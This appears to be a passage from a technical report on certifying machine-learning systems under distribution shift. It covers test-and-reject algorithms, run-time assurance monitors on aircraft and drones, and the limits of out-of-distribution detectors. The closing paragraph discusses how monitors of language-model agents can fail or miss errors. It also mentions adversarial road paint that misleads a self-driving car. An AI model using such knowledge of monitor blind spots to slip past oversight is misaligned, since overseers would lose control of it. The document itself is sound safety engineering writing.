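One method calculates the average of each input, of each product of two inputs, and so on up to products of k inputs, in both the old and new populations. It rejects if any average differs too much between the two, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the labeled data from the old population. The proof works for classes in which every model lies between two polynomials that are close together on average over the old population. A polynomial's average depends only on the averages that the algorithm has compared, so the two polynomials must also be close together on average over the new population. The accuracy guarantee therefore extends to the new population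 without requiring labels from it.

The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the class. In the formulas, d is the number of inputs, and constants and minor factors are omitted. A halfspace compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, so it amounts to a network with one unit. The last two rows are for predicting numbers instead of categories and come from *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025). The other rows come from Klivans and colleagues.

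| Model class | Assumption about the old inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a threshold of zero | Log-concave (a family that includes the bell curve) | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, if one is perfect on both populations | Bell curve | d^(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Bell curve or random bits | d^(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Random bits | d^(log s/ε) |
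| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, without extreme concentrations | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Networks of depth t with k units in the first hidden layer | Same as above | Polynomial in d, times 2^(k^1.5 × 2^(t−1)/ε) |

The result in the fifth row is an advance because it covers a simple kind of neural network with a manageable amount of computation. The last row covers deeper networks, but its formula gives about 2^40,000 steps for a depth of 3, 100 units in the first hidden layer and an ε of 0.1. Even comparing averages takes a lot of computation for images, because a full-size color image has about 6 million inputs, which form 19 trillion pairs.

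Some of this extra running time seems unavoidable. Klivans and colleagues proved that for certain classes, such as convex sets, certification takes far longer than ordinary learning. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) strengthened the error guarantee to λ + ε, whereas earlier versions also added the best model's error on the original data source. He also proved that, for halfspaces, a broad family of algorithms that includes most uses of gradient descent needs at least about d^(1/ε) steps to achieve this guarantee.

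These algorithms generally certify only models that they fit themselves. One test that Stavropoulos uses works with any model that has already been trained, including a deep network. It bounds how much the network's rate of disagreement with each model in a class of simple models can differ between the two populations. However, λ is then calculated for that class. If the best halfspace erred on 25% of snowless images and 30% of snowy ones, λ would be 55 points, and the bound on the detector's error would be at least 58%, however well the detector performed.

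A certificate also doesn't reveal λ. In the example of odd and even numbers, the averages nearly match, so a test of this kind could well accept in both worlds. The guarantee would hold in both, but in the second it would allow an error rate of 100%. Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm of this kind can avoid dependence on λ.

### Which assumptions developers can check

| Assumption | What can check it before deployment |
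|---|---|
| The model class can't tell the old and new inputs apart | Unlabeled new images, if the computation is feasible |
| The old data include every condition in the new data | Unlabeled new images, if the condition is visible in them |
| Each image has the same correct answer as before | Labeled new images |
| One model in the class does well on both populations | Labeled new images |
| Later images will come from the same population as the new sample | No data available in advance |

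Unlabeled images are most useful for finding reasons not to trust a model. If winter images are much brighter than any in the summer data, developers know that their summer error rate may not apply. Even if the winter images look the same as the summer ones, developers still need a reason to believe that the correct labels for such images haven't changed. For a vehicle detector, that reason might be that the same people are labeling the same kinds of vehicle over similar ground.

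A random sample of labeled snowy images can settle that question, because the calculation for ordinary trials then gives an upper bound on the detector's error rate in the population sampled, regardless of the divergence or λ.

But if those images came from January, they are no evidence that March will be similar. Snow melts into patches, and an opponent who learns how the detector works can repaint its trucks. One version of Rejectron handles even an opponent who chooses every new image after studying the model, as long as the algorithm can examine the whole batch before it answers. The drone's operators would have to collect a new batch and repeat the calculation whenever conditions might have changed.

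## Checking assumptions during operation

Operators can't collect a new batch of images every time the weather changes, so some of the checking has to happen on the drone. A run-time monitor is a component that checks during use whether stated assumptions still hold. Some monitors measure the system's behavior, and others measure how unusual its inputs are.

### A trusted controller in reserve

In run-time assurance, a learned controller operates the system while a much simpler program, which engineers have verified separately, tracks how close the system is to a safety boundary. If the system gets too close, the program switches control to a trusted fallback. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which uses no machine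 learning, already works this way, taking over from a human pilot who is about to fly into the ground.

Suppose a learned controller is flying a drone toward the edge of its permitted area, and the fallback is to brake. The monitor has to switch as soon as

distance to the edge ≤ v × t + v² / (2a) + e

Here v is the highest speed the drone can reach before the fallback takes over, t is the delay in switching, a is the braking deceleration and e is the largest error in the measured distance. At 15 meters per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared and an error of 3 meters, the switch has to happen 30 meters from the edge.

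The drone is guaranteed to stay inside the area, whatever the learned controller commands, if the position estimate is within e of the true position, the switch takes no longer than t, and the braking deceleration is at least a. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network behaves, so it doesn't matter whether anyone tested the network over snow. But snow can still violate the other conditions. For example, if ice on the rotors cuts the deceleration to 3 meters per second squared, the drone needs 45 meters to stop and could overshoot the edge by 15 meters.

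Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more elaborate version on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew DARPA's dogfights. Their program repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a backup maneuver immediately, here a level 180-degree turn. It finds the smallest safety margin, m, anywhere on that path and blends the two sets of commands:

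command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βm)

As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises from near zero, where the pilot has control, to 1, where the backup has control. The constant β determines how early the program intervenes. Singletary and colleagues prove that the margin never falls below zero if it starts at or above zero, the aircraft moves as their model predicts, and the backup maneuver ends in a state the aircraft can safely maintain.

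In September 2024 a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force in 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and position limits. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real flight controls respond in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The model also leaves out wind. An aircraft flying at 200 meters per second in a 60-degree bank takes about 18 seconds to turn parallel to a boundary ahead of it. A 20-meter-per-second tailwind would carry it about 370 meters closer to the boundary in that time.

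Fourteen successes alone would support only an upper limit of 19% on the failure rate. The flights are more useful for checking the model that the proof depends on, and the g-force results show where that model needs an extra margin. Larger margins would make the program intervene even farther from the altitude floor, and it already began intervening relatively far from it.

### Assured Autonomy's demonstrations

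DARPA's Assured Autonomy program applied the same idea to learned components. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace in which a network steered a taxiing aircraft using camera images, the same task as in the runway proofs. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centerline without using the network. One used satellite positioning, one looked for the painted line with conventional image processing, and one added up readings from motion sensors. One program selected the most reliable estimate, and another used it to order normal speed, slow taxiing or a halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

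To create failures, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They also trained a network on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. They measured the aircraft's position directly, so they didn't have to detect that the light was unfamiliar.

The monitors are also unreliable in some conditions. If snow covered the painted line and an enemy jammed the satellite signal, the aircraft would have only its motion sensors to estimate its position. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 meters per second squared would put that estimate off by half a meter after 10 seconds and 18 meters after a minute, so the aircraft would soon have to stop.

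DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports live trials on a small test aircraft. The assurance software detected an obstacle and steered around it, and it stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. HRL Laboratories built a monitor that measures how far an off-road military vehicle departs from the mathematical model used in its safety proofs. The program's manager said important work remained before such technology could be deployed, including making it robust to changes in the environment.

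*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later flight demonstration of a collision-avoidance network with two small aircraft. The network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. For each proposal, a monitor predicted the paths of the aircraft and the intruding aircraft, checked whether they stayed far enough apart, and selected one of the two routes. The scenarios included various encounter angles, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

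The network needed this supervision. With two hidden layers of 64 units, it was small enough for Cofer and two colleagues to analyze with a verifier. They proved that it always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. But it could fail to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance of 2,000 meters. In five of six standard encounters, it could give a command that the researchers considered wrong.

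Cofer's presentations are evidence that the design can work, but they don't include counts of runs or failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often it works. The selector's choice also depends on how accurately it predicts the intruder's path. If the intruder turns unexpectedly, both plans may be unsafe.

### Safety arguments that change during use

Engineers often set out the case for a system's safety as an assurance argument, a tree of claims in which evidence or smaller claims support each larger one. They traditionally finish this argument before deployment. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed making it a "dynamic, operational concept" that software keeps checking during use. Galois' *Assured Learning*, from a related Assured Autonomy project, describes a plan to reassess the level of assurance whenever a design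 assumption fails, and then to inform the user or change the system's behavior.

The claim that an undersea vehicle will safely follow the pipe it is inspecting might depend on two other claims, that its sensor images resemble the training images and that its position error is below 2 meters. If a monitor detects that the images no longer resemble the training images, the first of these claims fails and the vehicle can slow down or surface.

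The software can withdraw only claims that have a monitor. If the vehicle detector's argument doesn't include the assumption "no snow on the ground", its calculated assurance could stay high even when snow covers the ground.

### A detector with a known false-alarm rate

A more general monitor would recognize unfamiliar input without a list of conditions. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built an early one for a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. One version works as follows:

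1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the 8,160 images used to train the car's distance estimator. All of them show dry weather or light rain.
2. Score 2,040 further images from the same conditions by how much each differs from its reconstruction.
3. Score each new image in the same way. Its p-value is the share of the 2,040 images with scores at least as high, so a small p-value means an unusual image.
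4. Repeat step 3 for several slightly different reconstructions of the image, combine the p-values into one number, and raise an alarm when large values of that number accumulate.

If a new image comes from the same population as the 2,040 images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, as in conformal prediction. Its p-value will therefore be below 1% about 1% of the time. At 20 images per second, that would cause about 12 false alarms a minute, which is why step 4 is needed.

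A simple way to combine p-values is to convert each p-value p to 0.5/√p and multiply the results. A p-value of 0.25 gives a factor of 1, and a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, so ten p-values of 0.01 give a product of nearly 10 million. For independent p-values from familiar images, the product averages 1, so the chance that it reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Cai and Koutsoukos average over many formulas of this kind.

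However, their p-values aren't independent. All the reconstructions come from one camera image, so a single odd image can make every p-value small, as happened when a speed-limit sign came into view. The researchers set the final alarm threshold by searching for values that gave a short delay, so the theorem about a single p-value doesn't limit how often the final alarm is false.

In 92 of 200 simulated episodes, the rain became heavier than any in the training images. In one of these, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 meters and the car hit the vehicle ahead. Both versions of the detector caught the heavier rain in all 92 episodes. Depending on the settings, they took an average of 0.6 to just over 1 second to raise the alarm and gave zero to two false alarms in the other 108 episodes. At its starting speed, the car travels about 26 meters in a second. The simulation stopped at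 each alarm, so the study didn't test whether a fallback could still have prevented the crash.

With no misses in 92 episodes, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 3.2%, but only for episodes with this kind of simulated rain. No theorem limits the miss rate in other conditions. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, the p-value would still fall below 1% for 1% of familiar images, as guaranteed, but also for only 1% of snow images. A real score could flag even fewer snow images if smooth white fields happened to be easy to reconstruct.

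An unfamiliar image isn't always dangerous, either. In a second experiment, attackers painted lines on the simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar data in general from familiar examples alone. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that none can if the familiar and unfamiliar populations may overlap, because an image that could have come from either has no right answer.

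Detection can fail even when the populations are separate. An image unlike any in the training sample may be of a familiar kind that the sample missed, or the first of a new kind. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable with separate populations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a large enough sample includes every familiar input. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are far too many for any sample to include every familiar one.

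The results are more favorable under narrower assumptions, such as unfamiliar images that differ clearly in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that some of the negative results become positive if the required number of examples can vary from case to case, but developers then can't know in advance how many are enough. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

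*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical criticism. Many detectors treat an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's confidence in its answer is low. But a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence, much as the Air Force's target-recognition program reported high confidence on data from the wrong sensor. Other detectors measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. This fails if the network never learned the features that set the new images apart. For example, learning to tell cars from trucks doesn't require learning what distinguishes dogs from trucks.

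The researchers tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through. On average, the detectors also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Larger models did better, but even for the largest, a separate classifier trained on examples of both kinds failed to identify the familiar image in over 5% of familiar–unfamiliar pairs. No detector that relies on the same internal representation could be expected to do better.

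Common remedies also had drawbacks. Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%. For a vehicle detector, that loss could outweigh the benefit, because developers would rather have it find trucks in snow than merely report that snow is unusual. Image generators, a family that includes the autoencoder above, were also unreliable, and some that modeled familiar images better were worse at spotting unfamiliar ones.

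A weak detector can still reveal that a whole flight is unusual. If it flags 5% of familiar images and 40% of snowy ones, 100 snowy images will produce about 40 alarms, compared with about 5 for 100 familiar images. This works only if the unusual images raise the alarm rate. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors did about as well as chance on one set of striped textures, so collecting more such images wouldn't help.

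### What monitoring adds to tests, proofs and bounds

| Basis of the claim | What a monitor can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test record | Whether altitude, light and temperature are within the tested range | Nobody listed the condition that changed |
| Proof | Whether speeds, sensor errors and motion are within the model's limits | The violation is too sudden for a response |
| Statistical bound | Whether the inputs still resemble the sample | Similar-looking inputs now have different correct answers |

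Ordinary instruments may be better than a neural network at monitoring whether conditions still match those in a test record. A thermometer and a snow-cover map could keep the drone out of snow without analyzing any images, provided someone had anticipated snow.

Proofs often have numerical assumptions that are easy to check. The ACAS Xu proof covers speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, so a monitor could switch to another system whenever the aircraft slowed to 1,000. Wind is harder to check because the monitor may detect a gust only after it has moved the aircraft. The drone described earlier has to stay within 10 meters of a road and halves its distance from it each second. If it is 2 meters out and a gust pushes it 3 meters away from the road over the next second, it ends up 4 meters out. The monitor can then detect that the gust exceeded the proof's 1-meter limit and land the drone.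 But a 12-meter gust would put the drone 13 meters out before the monitor could respond.

An alarm shows that a statistical bound on the error rate may no longer apply, but it doesn't provide a new bound. A monitor that checks only the inputs also can't detect that the pale mounds beside the road are now parked cars instead of gravel, because detecting this change requires knowing the correct answers.

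Engineers can include the monitor in an overall calculation. Let f be the failure rate on ordinary flights, s the share of flights that meet snow, and m the share of those on which the monitor misses it. If the fallback always works and every missed snowy flight fails, then

overall failure rate ≤ f + s × m

With f at 1%, s at 10% and m at 20%, the limit is 3%. Measuring m is difficult because it requires flights over snow. Without those flights, m could be as high as 100%, which would make the limit 11%, the same as with no monitor.

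### Missions without a safe fallback

Stopping is a good fallback for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in flight. A drone can often return to base, which protects the drone but abandons the mission. If it lands in enemy territory instead, it is probably lost. A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can also be harmful when a whole fleet uses it at once, as when Waymo's cars stopped to wait for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout.

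For some tasks, nobody can write a simple monitor. To check a report that a field contains no vehicles, a monitor would have to find vehicles itself, which is the learned detector's job. Cofer raised this problem in 2020, asking whether engineers could define monitors and fallbacks that were easier to verify than the network.

Language-model agents have the same difficulty with much of their work. Simple limits can, for example, block an agent's connections to outside addresses or require a person's approval before it deletes files. These limits fail if someone configures them wrongly, as happened in Anthropic's security exercises. They also would not catch a misleading sentence in an intelligence summary or a plan that overlooks an enemy unit. A second language model could review the text, but it would also be a learned system, so developers would need evidence of how often it misses errors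 on unfamiliar subjects.
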